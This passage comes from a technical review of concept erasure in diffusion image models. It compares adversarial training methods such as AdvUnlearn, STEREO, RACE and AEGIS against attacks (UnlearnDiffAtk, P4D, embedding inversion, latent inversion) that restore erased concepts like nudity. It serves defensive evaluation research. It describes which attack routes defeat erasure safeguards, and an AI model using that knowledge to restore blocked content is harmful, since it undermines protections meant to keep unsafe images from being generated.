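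The one-step version of AdvUnlearn shows no sign of this on a large scale. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on fewer than 29% of prompts even with 40 steps, so the defence worked against more than the attack used in training. But Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the one-step attack succeeded against the finished model, and a large gap between that rate and UnlearnDiffAtk's would be the usual warning sign.

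The clearest sign of a similar problem in erasure comes from Yin and colleagues, who attacked nudity-erased models with embedding inversion, which searches far longer than most inner attacks. The attack succeeded 59.86% of the time against S-GRACE and 57.75% against AdvUnlearn, so S-GRACE lost the advantage it had under UnlearnDiffAtk. It succeeded 71.13% of the time against RACE but only 5.63% against STEREO, which trains against this attack. Yin and colleagues attribute S-GRACE's weakness to its single-sample search, which represents the concept less well than embedding inversion's extensive sampling.

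This shows that robustness to one search can be a poor guide to robustness to another, but the failure differs from the one in classifiers, where researchers keep the permitted changes fixed and only make the search stronger. Embedding inversion also changes what the attacker may do, because it can use token embeddings that match no word. A direct test would attack a RACE model within the same bound of 0.1, but with many more steps, timesteps and starting points. If the attack's success rate rose sharply, the model would have learned mainly to resist the ten-step attack used in training.

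### Do the searches run out?

The choice of inner attack depends on whether stronger searches keep finding new inputs that restore the concept. If such inputs eventually run out, a thorough search repeated a few times should be enough, as STEREO assumes. Otherwise, each round of training blocks some inputs but leaves others that the next attacker can search for.

A search for adversarial prompts can fail because the concept has been erased or because the search missed it. Yin and colleagues generated a picture from each of S-GRACE's 32 adversarial prompts and measured how well it matched the concept. The average CLIP scores (times 100) were low for churches (20.22) and illegal activity (20.83), compared with 27.66 for nudity. For churches, the first two rounds had almost completely erased the concept, so later searches found little. For illegal activity, the search missed the concept in every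 round. UnlearnDiffAtk then succeeded on 4% of church prompts and 73.47% of illegal-activity prompts.

Other attacks can still succeed after one attack's success rate plateaus. Doubling S-GRACE's samples from 32 to 64 prevented only one more success by UnlearnDiffAtk, yet embedding inversion still worked on more than half of the prompts against the 32-sample model. STEREO and Nguyen and colleagues both found that embedding inversion rarely succeeded once training had covered two or three of the tokens it finds. This is the best evidence that a search can run out of attacks to find, but it shows only that one kind of search had stopped working.

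Training can't continue until attacks find nothing for every erasure method, since RECE's edits always leave an embedding that recovers the concept exactly. A more useful standard is how much searching it takes to restore the concept. Researchers could run the same attack with more and more steps and starting points on an erased model and on one that never learned the concept. If it took as much searching to produce the concept with the erased model as with the other one, further adversarial training would have little left to remove.

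## Whether robustness has to cost image quality

Adversarially trained models usually generate worse pictures than the models they came from. Some researchers attribute this to overlap between concepts, which means no edit can block every way of generating nudity without also affecting swimwear, portraits and statues. Others argue that current training objectives change far more of the model than erasure requires. Better methods could avoid the damage from unnecessary changes, but not the damage from overlap.

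Most methods have a setting that trades robustness against image quality, such as the weight on AdvUnlearn's retain set or RECE's penalty on embedding length. A trade-off within one method doesn't show whether the loss of quality is inherent to robustness or comes from the method's objective. If the loss is inherent, every method should run into the same limit. If it comes from the objective, a better objective should give more robustness at the same image quality.

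### What overlap predicts

Kim and colleagues tried two variations of RACE on nudity, one with a penalty on the weights and one that also erased related keywords.

| Training | UnlearnDiffAtk ASR (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| RACE | 47 | 25.16 |
| RACE with a weight penalty | 62 | 24.42 |
| RACE with related keywords also erased | 46 | 30.97 |

The penalty improved the FID by only 0.74, while the attack succeeded on about 21 more of the 142 prompts, a gap of about two and a half standard errors. RACE also made models less accurate on object classes they were supposed to keep. Both results fit the idea that making erasure more robust makes the model worse at generating other content.

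The keyword experiment fits a trade-off between robustness and image quality less well, because the extra words raised the FID by almost 6 points and barely improved robustness. Using the perturbed embedding throughout RACE's loss made both robustness and image quality worse, so an objective can evidently reduce image quality without improving robustness.

*Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that concepts overlap in the layers that many methods edit. It compared the keys and values that cross-attention computes for different concepts. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 between a celebrity and a related general word, and still 0.37 between a celebrity and a randomly chosen object class. Editing these linear layers without accounting for this similarity will therefore affect even unrelated concepts.

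But part of the similarity is common to nearly all concepts, and an edit could in principle leave that part alone and change only what distinguishes the erased concept. This is much harder for close neighbours, such as two painters or two actors, because they differ less. Overlap is therefore a reason to expect lasting damage to close neighbours, but not necessarily to other concepts.

### An adversarial search for the target

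Bui and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to reduce the damage from erasure. In *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, they used adversarial prompts to help the model keep harmless features related to the erased concept, such as signs of a person's gender when erasing nudity. Their later method, AGE, also adapts the target it maps the erased concept to. AGE preserves image quality very well but offers little protection against attacks. In tests reported in *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), it had an FID of 16.79 after erasing nudity, almost the same as the original model's 16.70, but UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 90.14% of prompts.

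AEGIS (Adversarial Erasure with Gradient-Informed Synergy), published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, is meant to improve robustness and utility together. It retrains the denoiser. Its inner attack resembles AdvUnlearn's, but AEGIS also searches for the target of the erasure.

Li and colleagues began by measuring how far apart the denoiser's noise predictions were for five words: "nudity", "naked", "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". The predictions for "nudity" and "naked" were close together, while the other three were further away. After ESD erased "nudity", the predictions for "nudity" and "naked" were far from the original model's, but those for the other three had changed little. Li and colleagues concluded that a target based on one word leaves much of the concept in place.

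AEGIS therefore replaces the word in ESD's target with a learned embedding $a$, the adversarial erasure target, which consists of the concept's prompt with one learned token in front. With $\theta^*$ for the original weights and $c$ for the concept's name, the search lowers

$$\lVert\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,a)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2+\lVert\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,a)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2$$

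The first term draws the original model's prediction for $a$ towards the edited model's prediction for the concept, and the second draws it towards the original model's own prediction for the concept. The denoiser then trains on

$$L_e=\left\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c^*)-\left(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,a)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\right]\right)\right\rVert_2^2$$

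where $c^*$ is an adversarial prompt. This is ESD's loss with $c^*$ as the input and $a$ in the target. Both searches take a single step of size 0.001 per training iteration and continue from the previous iteration's result, so AEGIS avoids AdvUnlearn's 30 steps. On one RTX A6000 graphics card, 1,000 iterations took 2 hours, compared with 1 hour for ESD and 31 for AdvUnlearn.

The paper's explanation of why this works is less convincing than its results. The abstract describes $a$ as near the centre of the concept's meaning, but an appendix describes it as deliberately far from that centre. The formula supports the abstract, since both its terms keep $a$ close to a prediction for the concept.

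The formula also doesn't push the model further than ESD does. A sum of squared distances to two points is smallest halfway between them, so a perfect search would find the midpoint between the edited and original predictions. Let $u$ be the prediction without a prompt and $o$ the original prediction for the concept. With $\eta=1$ and the concept's plain name as input, ESD moves the model to $u-(o-u)$. With the midpoint in place of $o$, training would settle at $u-\tfrac{1}{3}(o-u)$, only a third as far beyond $u$. Extra distance is therefore unlikely to explain the robustness. It may instead come from the target changing throughout training, because the real search is slow and starts from a random token.

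### Preserving other concepts without a retain set

AEGIS keeps the weights near their original values with the retention loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert_2^2$ instead of using a retain set. Li and colleagues argue that a small retain set can't represent everything a model learned from its huge training data, and may accidentally reteach the erased concept.

A constant penalty of this kind would resist every change, including the changes that erasure needs. AEGIS applies it only when the next erasing step would take the weights further from the original. Let $r=\theta-\theta^*$ be the change so far and $g$ the gradient of the erasing loss. A step along $-g$ increases the distance when $g\cdot r$ is negative, and in that case the method replaces $g$ with

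$$\hat g=g-\omega\,\frac{g\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert_2^2}\,r$$

The step is unchanged when $\omega=0$, and when $\omega=1$ the correction removes all of the step's component that points directly away from the original weights. For example, if the weights have so far moved in the direction $(1,0)$ and the next step would be $(3,4)$, the corrected step is $(0,4)$, so the model still changes, but only at right angles to its earlier movement.

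The correction slows erasure but doesn't reverse it. To a first approximation, the corrected step reduces the erasing loss by $1-\omega\cos^2\phi$ times as much as the original step does, where $\phi$ is the angle between $g$ and $r$. This factor is 0.64 in the example, and it reaches zero only when $\omega=1$ and the erasing step points directly away from the original weights.

Li and colleagues start $\omega$ at 0 so that early training concentrates on erasure, and they say it rises towards 1 as conflicts appear. But their update rule, which raises $\omega$ by 0.1 when a conflict follows a step without one, generally lowers it when one conflict follows another.

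They also prove two theorems. The first shows that training reaches either a minimum of the erasing loss or a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed, if the loss is smooth and convex and the steps are small enough. A denoiser's loss isn't convex, and they present the result as guidance for the design, not as a guarantee for real models.

Under the second theorem, which concerns utility, a corrected step leaves the retention loss no higher than an uncorrected one if the loss curves steeply enough. One condition is that the curvature be at least 2 divided by the learning rate, which comes to 200,000 at the rate Li and colleagues used. Their retention loss has a curvature of 1 in every direction, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

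For this loss, the conclusion follows from geometry, because a step with less outward movement ends closer to the starting weights. But a small change to the weights can still ruin the model's images of a particular concept, so experiments are needed to tell whether the method preserves image quality.

### What AEGIS achieved

On nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against AEGIS on 8.45% of prompts, and P4D succeeded on 12.06%. AEGIS had an FID of 17.43, only 0.73 above the original model's, and a CLIP score of 0.303, down from 0.311. Against STEREO, the same attacks succeeded on 14.08% and 45.77% of prompts, and STEREO had an FID of 18.27 and a CLIP score of 0.286. The eight-prompt gap between AEGIS and STEREO under UnlearnDiffAtk could be due to chance, but the gap under P4D is far too large for that. AEGIS trains against a loss of the same form as P4D's, which probably helps it resist that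 attack.

The experiments with parts of the method removed bear more directly on the trade-off, since everything else stays the same.

| Model, nudity erased | UnlearnDiffAtk ASR (%) | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | 8.45 | 17.43 | 0.305 |
| Without the adversarial target | 52.11 | 17.54 | 0.305 |
| With a COCO retain set in place of the weight penalty | 9.93 | 18.15 | 0.295 |
| Without the gradient correction | 26.24 | 19.84 | 0.284 |
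| With $\omega$ fixed at 1 | 14.08 | 17.31 | 0.308 |

Adding the adversarial target lowered the attack's success rate by 44 points and left the FID and CLIP score almost unchanged, which suggests that robustness doesn't always require a loss of image quality. The gradient correction improved both robustness and image quality. The retain set reduced robustness only slightly. The attack succeeded on only about two more prompts than against the full method, so there is no sign here that the retention data restored the model's ability to generate nudity.

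The comparison with AdvUnlearn needs more care because Li and colleagues applied every method to the denoiser, while Zhang and colleagues recommend applying AdvUnlearn to the text encoder. Li and colleagues' entry for AdvUnlearn on nudity also seems to combine results from two models. The success rate of 64.79% matches Zhang and colleagues' result for the denoiser, but the FID of 19.34 and the CLIP score of 0.290 match their results for the text encoder.

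AEGIS looks less exceptional compared with the published results for the hardened encoder. Both papers use 10,000 COCO prompts and report an FID of 16.70 for the unedited model, so their scores should be roughly comparable.

| Erased concept | ASR (%), AEGIS | ASR (%), AdvUnlearn encoder | FID, AEGIS | FID, AdvUnlearn encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 8.45 | 21.13 | 17.43 | 19.34 |
| Van Gogh's style | 12 | 2 | 17.25 | 16.96 |
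| Church | 6 | 6 | 19.06 | 18.06 |
| Parachute | 16 | 14 | 17.78 | 17.78 |
| Tench | 6 | 4 | 17.26 | 17.26 |
| Garbage truck | 8 | 8 | 19.84 | 17.92 |

AEGIS clearly does better on nudity. On styles and objects, the encoder is about as robust or more so, and its FID is the same or better. The FIDs for parachutes and tench are identical, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, so one or both may be copying errors.

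AEGIS also did worse on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 26.76% of nudity prompts, 28% of Van Gogh prompts and 16% of church prompts. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the newer model's different text encoder and training data make its concepts overlap more, but they didn't measure the overlap. After nudity was erased, the FID was still close to the unedited model's, at 17.08 compared with 16.15.

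### Damage that FID misses

A good FID doesn't show that a model can still generate everything other than the erased concept. The images used to compute it usually come from captions of everyday scenes, so the score hardly changes if the model can no longer generate one actor or one breed of dog.

How much STEREO appears to reduce image quality depends heavily on the measure. Li and colleagues measured an FID of 18.27 for STEREO after nudity erasure, almost the same as ESD's 18.18. Chatthee and colleagues used CMMD, a distance between two sets of images based on CLIP features, which they consider more stable than FID and closer to human judgement. Comparing each edited model with the original on 5,000 COCO captions, they found a distance (times 1,000) of 139.47 for STEREO, ten times ESD's 13.94.

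The 2025 study by Lu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They erased objects and artists' styles one at a time and prompted each edited model for the others. A classifier recognised the requested object in 75.0% of pictures for UCE, 71.7% for RECE, 70.4% for ESD-u and 52.8% for STEREO. Objects such as golf balls and churches have little in common, so STEREO's large loss looks more like the result of an imprecise edit than of unavoidable overlap between concepts.

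CLIP scores can hide damage too. Lee and colleagues combined a denoiser edited to erase 50 celebrities with a text encoder they had edited to erase nudity. Accuracy on the celebrities to be kept fell from 88.5% with the original encoder to 79.3% with the edited one. Yet the combined model's CLIP score on ordinary captions was 0.304, not far below the unedited model's 0.315.

Chatthee and colleagues argue that the hardest test of concept erasure is whether it preserves the concept's closest neighbours. When they erase Barack Obama, for example, they check whether the model can still draw Will Smith. They find that existing methods can preserve everyday scenes but still damage these neighbours, where overlap with the erased concept predicts the most harm.

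### Less damage without adversarial training

Two recent methods try to limit the damage to image quality by using a more careful objective, without running attacks during training. One of them, HiRM, edits the first block of the text encoder and did well on the probes that Lu and colleagues devised. Lee and colleagues report that the erased concept appeared in 9.4% of pictures when the edited model finished an image that the original model had begun, and in 7.0% when noise was added. The edited model drew unrelated concepts correctly 81.1% of the time.

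STEREO's recovery rates were somewhat lower, at 3.2% and 1.1%, so HiRM doesn't match its robustness, but HiRM does much less damage. Both probes also keep the concept's name in the prompt. HiRM's encoder was trained to misdirect that name, while its denoiser is unchanged.

The 81.1% figure probably overstates HiRM's accuracy slightly. The original model drew the same objects correctly 78.0% of the time in the study by Lu and colleagues, and erasing one concept shouldn't make a model better at the others. Lee and colleagues took the other methods' scores from that study and ran only HiRM themselves, so differences in setup may explain a few points, but they are unlikely to explain the 28-point gap to STEREO.

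Lee and colleagues tested the objective more cleanly by always training the first block but computing the loss at different layers. With the loss on the last block's output projection, 2.47% of pictures from a set of I2P prompts showed nudity, and the CLIP score (times 100) was 30.14, compared with 31.00 for the original model. With the loss on the same projection in the second block, the nudity rate was 3.65% and the CLIP score was 25.76. Both versions trained the same weights, but computing the loss at the last block erased slightly more nudity and lowered the CLIP score far less. The experiment used ordinary prompts, so it doesn't show that the same holds under attack.

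HiRM's results also contain a sign of overlap. When Lee and colleagues erased six styles at once by averaging six separate edits, accuracy on objects stayed at 98.8%, but accuracy on other styles was only 65.6%, compared with about 89% and 93% for the two versions of HiRM when erasing a single style. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to the simple averaging, and a better way of combining edits might help, but nearly all the damage was to concepts related to the erased ones.

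Push–pull anchoring, the method of Chatthee and colleagues, tries to protect those neighbours by limiting how far the erased concept moves. It trains only the key and value matrices of cross-attention. Let $c$ be the embedding of the erased concept, $g$ that of a more general word such as "person", and $\text{sim}$ the cosine similarity. Two of its loss terms are

$$L_{\text{push}}=\max\left(\text{sim}(Wc,W^{\text{old}}c)-m_{\text{push}},\,0\right)$$

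$$L_{\text{pull}}=\max\left(m_{\text{pull}}-\frac{\text{sim}(Wc,W^{\text{old}}g)}{\text{sim}(W^{\text{old}}c,W^{\text{old}}g)},\,0\right)$$

The push term moves the concept's keys and values away from their old direction until the similarity drops to $m_{\text{push}}$. The pull term makes them keep a fixed share of their original similarity to the general word. Both terms are zero once the matrices meet these limits, so they stop moving the concept. Two more terms preserve the general word and the model's predictions without a prompt.

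The pull term uses a share of the starting similarity because that similarity ranges from 0.13 to 0.88 among the 50 celebrities. With $m_{\text{pull}}=0.4$, the celebrities at these extremes have to keep similarities of about 0.05 and 0.35. A fixed threshold gave a worse balance between erasure and preservation in the paper's tests.

Varying $m_{\text{push}}$ produces a curve of erasure against preservation rather than a single score. On celebrities, artists' styles and trademarked characters or products, Chatthee and colleagues found that no competing method erased more at the same level of preservation. Their results on nudity, with success rates in percent, show what remains unresolved.

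| Method | Plain prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk | Embedding inversion | CMMD × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 26 | 92 | 69 | 13.94 |
| UCE | 41 | 92 | 79 | 4.05 |
| DUO | 2 | 47 | 1 | 6.44 |
| STEREO | 0 | 8 | 4 | 139.47 |
| Push–pull anchoring | 8 | 83 | 20 | 1.43 |

Push–pull anchoring changed ordinary pictures least, but UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded against it on 83% of prompts. Chatthee and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't built to resist attacks and suggest adding STEREO's search for adversarial prompts. They don't report testing that combination, so it is unknown whether it would still change ordinary pictures so little.

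The rate for embedding inversion may be lower because that attack usually reuses one learned embedding, whereas UnlearnDiffAtk optimises each prompt separately.

DUO, which trains the denoiser on preferences between pictures, is a better counterexample to the claim that the trade-off is inherent. It resisted both attacks far better than ESD and changed ordinary pictures less than half as much. Chatthee and colleagues found it less successful on the other kinds of concept.

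Much of the damage to unrelated pictures seems avoidable, since DUO and the AEGIS experiments both show large gains in robustness with little or no loss on the usual measures. The evidence is much weaker for close neighbours. Li and colleagues report no neighbour test for AEGIS, and push–pull anchoring protects neighbours but withstands UnlearnDiffAtk poorly. No method in these comparisons has shown both strong robustness and well-preserved neighbours on the same model.

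### Why scores from different papers can't be ranked together

The same method can score very differently from one paper to the next, which makes it hard to settle the question with a combined ranking. The table gives UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate, in percent, on models with nudity erased.

| Method | Li and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Chatthee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 73.24 | 74.65 | 92 |
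| UCE | 79.58 | 35.21 | 92 |
| RECE | 72.54 | 21.83 | not tested |
| STEREO | 14.08 | not tested | 8 |

UCE is slightly weaker than ESD in the first column, far stronger in the second and equal to it in the third.

One reason the results differ is that the two papers erased different terms. Lee and colleagues trained every method to erase nine terms, including "topless" and "buttocks", while Gong and colleagues trained RECE to erase only "nudity". The longer list probably explains both RECE's lower success rate and its poor CLIP score of 0.277, compared with about 0.31 in the original tests. If so, RECE has its own steep trade-off between robustness and image quality, and the two papers measured it at different points.

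The prompts and the detector also matter, as the conflicting nudity results for STEREO suggest. Lee and colleagues also had a vision-language model rate the safety of images generated from Ring-A-Bell's prompts. RECE had tied for first under NudeNet but came third in the vision-language model's ratings, and TraSCE, which steers generation without changing the weights, dropped from fifth to eighth.

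FID scores are also hard to compare across papers. RACE's 25.16 can't be compared with AEGIS's 17.43, which comes from twice as many pictures. The reference pictures differ too. Zhang and colleagues compare with photographs and report 18.18 for ESD, while Lee and colleagues report 3.91 for the same method, apparently because they compare with the original model's own output. The two scores could therefore describe equally good pictures.

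Scores from different runs may not be comparable even when they appear in one table. On UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 60 painting styles and 20 kinds of object, Lee and colleagues list 39.4% accuracy on other objects after UCE erases one, and 98.4% after RECE does. RECE starts with UCE's edit and then erases more, so it is unlikely to preserve other objects better. But the UCE score comes from the benchmark's developers, whereas Lee and colleagues ran RECE themselves, and the two runs may have used different settings or different lists of concepts to preserve.

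## Whether the robustness holds against attacks not used in training

UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds fairly rarely against AdvUnlearn, but researchers disagree about whether this shows robustness to an unseen attack. Zhang and colleagues call UnlearnDiffAtk an "unseen attack strategy" for the text encoder they trained. *BARRIER* (2026), which presents an erasure method without adversarial training, counts AdvUnlearn among the methods "optimized directly against these attacks", which include UnlearnDiffAtk. Both descriptions are partly right, because an attack not used in training can still share features with those that were.

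### How new an attack can be

An attack can depart from a method's training in three ways, and each gives less reason than the last to expect the defence to hold:

- a new objective, where the attack alters the same kind of input as the inner attack but uses a different loss to choose between candidates;
- a new kind of input, such as an embedding learned from pictures;
- a new route, where the attacker leaves the text alone and alters the starting latent or the weights.

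Embedding inversion learns a token from pictures of the concept, without using the concept's name. All five inner attacks also use vectors that match no word, but the searches in Receler, RACE, RECE and AdvUnlearn stay tied to the name. Embedding inversion is therefore a new kind of input for those four methods, while STEREO already uses it as its training attack.

*Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) lists several attacks that work in new ways. Some start from an image or use no text, and others fine-tune the erased model or use its weights from before the erasure. Robustness tests seldom include them. *BARRIER* and *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) both test with UnlearnDiffAtk, Ring-A-Bell and embedding inversion, the same three attacks that Srivatsan and colleagues chose for STEREO, and all three act through the text encoder.

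### Why UnlearnDiffAtk is only slightly new to AdvUnlearn

AdvUnlearn's inner attack puts one learned vector in front of the concept's name and optimizes it so that the unlearned model's noise prediction matches the original model's. Zhang and colleagues tested the finished encoder with UnlearnDiffAtk, which put five tokens in front of each nudity prompt and three in front of each style or object prompt. The attack selected tokens that helped the model predict the noise in a picture of the concept. This objective differs from the one used in training, but the tokens go in the same position as the training vector and are more constrained because they must come from the dictionary.

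Zhang and colleagues also tested AdvUnlearn against P4D, which uses the same loss as their inner attack. P4D succeeded on 28 of 142 nudity prompts, compared with 30 for UnlearnDiffAtk. They expected P4D to do worse because AdvUnlearn's encoder was trained against its loss. But P4D also did slightly worse than UnlearnDiffAtk on ESD (71.27% against 73.24%) and UCE (75.35% against 79.58%), which were trained against neither attack. So the small gap for AdvUnlearn is no evidence that its encoder is especially resistant to the loss used in its training.

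AdvUnlearn's robustness doesn't seem to depend on the attacker using a particular loss, which is a strength. But this also means that a low success rate for UnlearnDiffAtk is weak evidence that AdvUnlearn would resist attacks that differ in more than the loss.

### Four attacks on the same encoders

Zhang and colleagues tested their encoders against attacks that differ more from those used in training: UnlearnDiffAtk, embedding inversion, PEZ and PH2P. PH2P, from *Prompting Hard or Hardly Prompting*, generates a whole prompt to fit a target picture, as PEZ does, but with a different objective. The table gives the attacks' success rates in percent.

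| Erased concept | UnlearnDiffAtk | Embedding inversion | PEZ | PH2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 21.13 | 39.44 | 3.52 | 5.63 |
| Van Gogh's style | 2 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Church | 6 | 36 | 2 | 4 |
| Parachute | 14 | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Tench | 4 | 24 | 0 | 2 |
| Garbage truck | 8 | 44 | 4 | 6 |

Embedding inversion succeeded more often than UnlearnDiffAtk on every concept. For nudity, it succeeded on 56 prompts and UnlearnDiffAtk on 30, a difference of more than three standard errors. Across the four objects, it succeeded on 76 of 200 prompts, compared with 16 for UnlearnDiffAtk. An operator who saw only the UnlearnDiffAtk results would have thought that Van Gogh's style was almost completely safe from attack.

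The low success rates for PEZ and PH2P are weaker evidence of robustness than they look, because an attack that fails against almost every model is a poor test of a defence. PEZ was also weak against plain ESD in the tests by Kim and colleagues.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the success of embedding inversion to its larger search space. Some of the successes may also come from teaching the model the concept again through the example pictures, but the distinction doesn't matter to an operator who wants to keep the concept out of the output.

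### How STEREO's rivals fared under embedding inversion

Srivatsan and colleagues also ran embedding inversion against RACE, RECE and AdvUnlearn. For nudity, they used 95 prompts from I2P. For Van Gogh and the tench, they used one short prompt each and generated 500 images per model with different starting noise. MACE, which erases many concepts at once, is the only method without adversarial training that appears in all three tests. The table gives success rates in percent.

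| Model | Nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk | Nudity, inversion | Van Gogh, inversion | Tench, inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 90.27 | 94.73 | 68.0 | 97.2 |
| MACE | 41.93 | 66.31 | 54.6 | 96.2 |
| RACE | 30.68 | 83.15 | 95.6 | 92.6 |
| RECE | 53.08 | 46.31 | 55.2 | 93.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 3.40 | 66.31 | 51.8 | 91.0 |
| STEREO | 4.21 | 4.21 | 17.0 | 9.8 |

AdvUnlearn resisted UnlearnDiffAtk far better than MACE did, but the two performed almost equally under embedding inversion on all three concepts. Embedding inversion also had a success rate of 66.31% for nudity against Ablating, which, like MACE, has no adversarial training. RACE did hardly better than ESD, the model it starts from, with 79 successful attacks on the 95 nudity prompts compared with 82. Adversarial training therefore gave AdvUnlearn and RACE considerable protection against text attacks but almost none against a learned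 token.

RECE is a partial exception because it gave some protection for nudity but none for the tench. It cut the rate for nudity from UCE's 70.52% to 46.31%, a difference of more than three standard errors, so its inner attack evidently removed some of the weaknesses that embedding inversion exploits.

Srivatsan and colleagues were comparing their own method, STEREO, with its competitors, and STEREO trains against embedding inversion, so its lead in the last three columns is expected. The results for the other methods are harder to dismiss, because a successful attack reveals a real weakness no matter who runs it, unless the testers trained the defence badly. There is little sign that they trained AdvUnlearn badly, since it did much better against UnlearnDiffAtk in their tests than in those by Zhang and colleagues.

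The exact rates are less certain. For the tench, Srivatsan and colleagues report 91.0% against AdvUnlearn, while Zhang and colleagues report 24%. The prompts may explain much of this gap, because a learned token probably has more influence in a short prompt than in the 50 longer, more detailed ones that Zhang and colleagues used. Luck may also matter a lot, since each set of 500 images depended on a single search, and RACE's rate for Van Gogh was 95.6%, well above the unedited model's 68.0%.

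### Tests by other groups

Some results that look like independent confirmation are copied from earlier work. *BARRIER* and *UnHype* list the same success rates, FIDs and CLIP scores for AdvUnlearn and STEREO as Srivatsan and colleagues, to the second decimal. *UnHype* reports a perfect score for its own method against UnlearnDiffAtk but no result for embedding inversion, so it remains unclear whether the method shares AdvUnlearn's weakness.

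Nguyen and colleagues ran their own tests, although they too were proposing a rival method. RACE and AdvUnlearn withstood UnlearnDiffAtk for object subclasses, artistic styles and particular instances, but not for people's identities. Embedding inversion defeated both. Nguyen and colleagues think both methods erase adversarial tokens that represent only part of the concept. When they erased several concepts from one model, RACE and AdvUnlearn were again highly vulnerable to embedding inversion, while STEREO removed the concepts but damaged image quality.

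Outside tests of STEREO show the opposite pattern. Embedding inversion succeeded at most about 6% of the time in tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Yin and colleagues, and Chatthee and colleagues. Text attacks succeeded more often, with UnlearnDiffAtk reaching 31.0% of nudity prompts in Yin and colleagues' test and P4D reaching 45.77% in Li and colleagues'. This is surprising because an attacker who controls the embeddings can do everything a text attacker can, and more. Embedding inversion evidently misses some of the attacks available to it, perhaps because it usually reuses one token for every prompt.

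AdvUnlearn and STEREO each do best against attacks that resemble the ones they were trained against, so their ranking depends on the attack used to compare them.

Komaei Koma and colleagues also tested Receler independently against text attacks. Ring-A-Bell succeeded on 1.38% of nudity prompts, close to the 1.1% that Huang and colleagues reported, and UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 19.14%. Yin and colleagues reported a rate more than twice as high for UnlearnDiffAtk, at 42.3%.

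None of these outside tests includes AEGIS or S-GRACE. Li et al. and Yin et al. measured the robustness of their own methods, and another group might get quite different numbers, as happened with STEREO. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) independently examines AdvUnlearn and STEREO, but for damage to neighbouring concepts rather than robustness.

### Defences for which every attack is new

A method trained without an inner attack can't overfit to one, so any robustness it has should depend less on the kind of search an attack uses. *BARRIER* is an example. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against it on 37.89% of nudity prompts, far more than against AdvUnlearn. But embedding inversion succeeded on only 13.68%, much less than against RACE, RECE and AdvUnlearn, which all trained on adversarial inputs.

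Komaei Koma and colleagues obtained a similar benefit by selecting the starting noise in training adaptively instead of drawing it at random. Their scheme doesn't search for prompts. It lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against ESD from 76.35% to 23.28%. Ring-A-Bell's success rate fell less, from 45.68% to 35.55%. For Receler, which already trains against adversarial prompts, the scheme lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's rate from 19.14% to 11.88%.

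Both results come from the methods' own developers, but they suggest that a defence can become robust to an attack without training on anything like it. The results of RACE and AdvUnlearn under embedding inversion might otherwise cast doubt on this.

### When the attacker supplies a picture

*M-ErasureBench*, released in December 2025, tests erasure through the starting latent as well as through text and embeddings. It covers ESD, UCE and Receler, of which only Receler has adversarial training. The benchmark erases each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, generates 150 images per class for each kind of input, and uses GroundingDINO to look for the erased object.

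The new route is latent inversion, a common step in image editing. Some samplers add no randomness after the initial noise, so software can run them in reverse to turn a finished picture into a noisy latent that would produce it. Generating from that latent brings back much of the original picture. The benchmark tests inversion on the unedited model, to represent an attacker without access to the erased weights, and on the erased model. It also tests embeddings learned on each of these models, with a separate embedding for each example picture. The table gives the percentage of images that contained the erased object.

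| Input | Prepared on | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | – | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Ring-A-Bell prompts | – | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Learned embedding | unedited model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Learned embedding, noisy example pictures | unedited model | 74.0 | 54.2 | 15.1 |
| Learned embedding | erased model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Inverted picture, concept named | unedited model | 39.5 | 34.7 | 28.0 |
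| Inverted picture, concept named | erased model | 57.5 | 91.2 | 59.7 |
| Inverted picture, empty prompt | unedited model | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Inverted picture, empty prompt | erased model | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |

Receler did best against both text and learned embeddings. Adding noise to the example pictures made the embeddings much more effective against ESD and UCE but barely affected Receler. Receler's advantage over ESD disappeared when the attack used an inverted picture and an empty prompt.

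Results with plain prompts did not reliably predict which objects would return under attack. With plain prompts, the dog and bird erasers let the object through in only 2.0% and 2.7% of images. With embeddings learned on the erased model, dogs appeared in 92.0% of images and birds in 18.0%. Each example picture had its own embedding, so one lucky search can't explain the difference.

The figures above 90% in the last row are weaker evidence of failed erasure than they seem. If the same denoiser runs the process backwards and then forwards, with an empty prompt both times, it should roughly recover the original image, so even a model that had never learned about aeroplanes might reproduce one. The row above is more informative because the erased denoiser starts from a latent that a different network produced. In that row, UCE still reproduced the object in 95.2% of images, probably because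 its edit hardly changes what the model does without a prompt.

Receler's 79.0% in that row is relevant to the original argument for the method. Huang and colleagues placed the eraser after cross-attention so that it could respond to the object itself, whichever word had prompted it. But the output of cross-attention is a weighted sum of values computed from the prompt. With an empty prompt, none of those values describes the object, so the eraser can detect it only through the weights. When the prompt names the concept, the values also carry information about it, and the rate falls to 28.0%.

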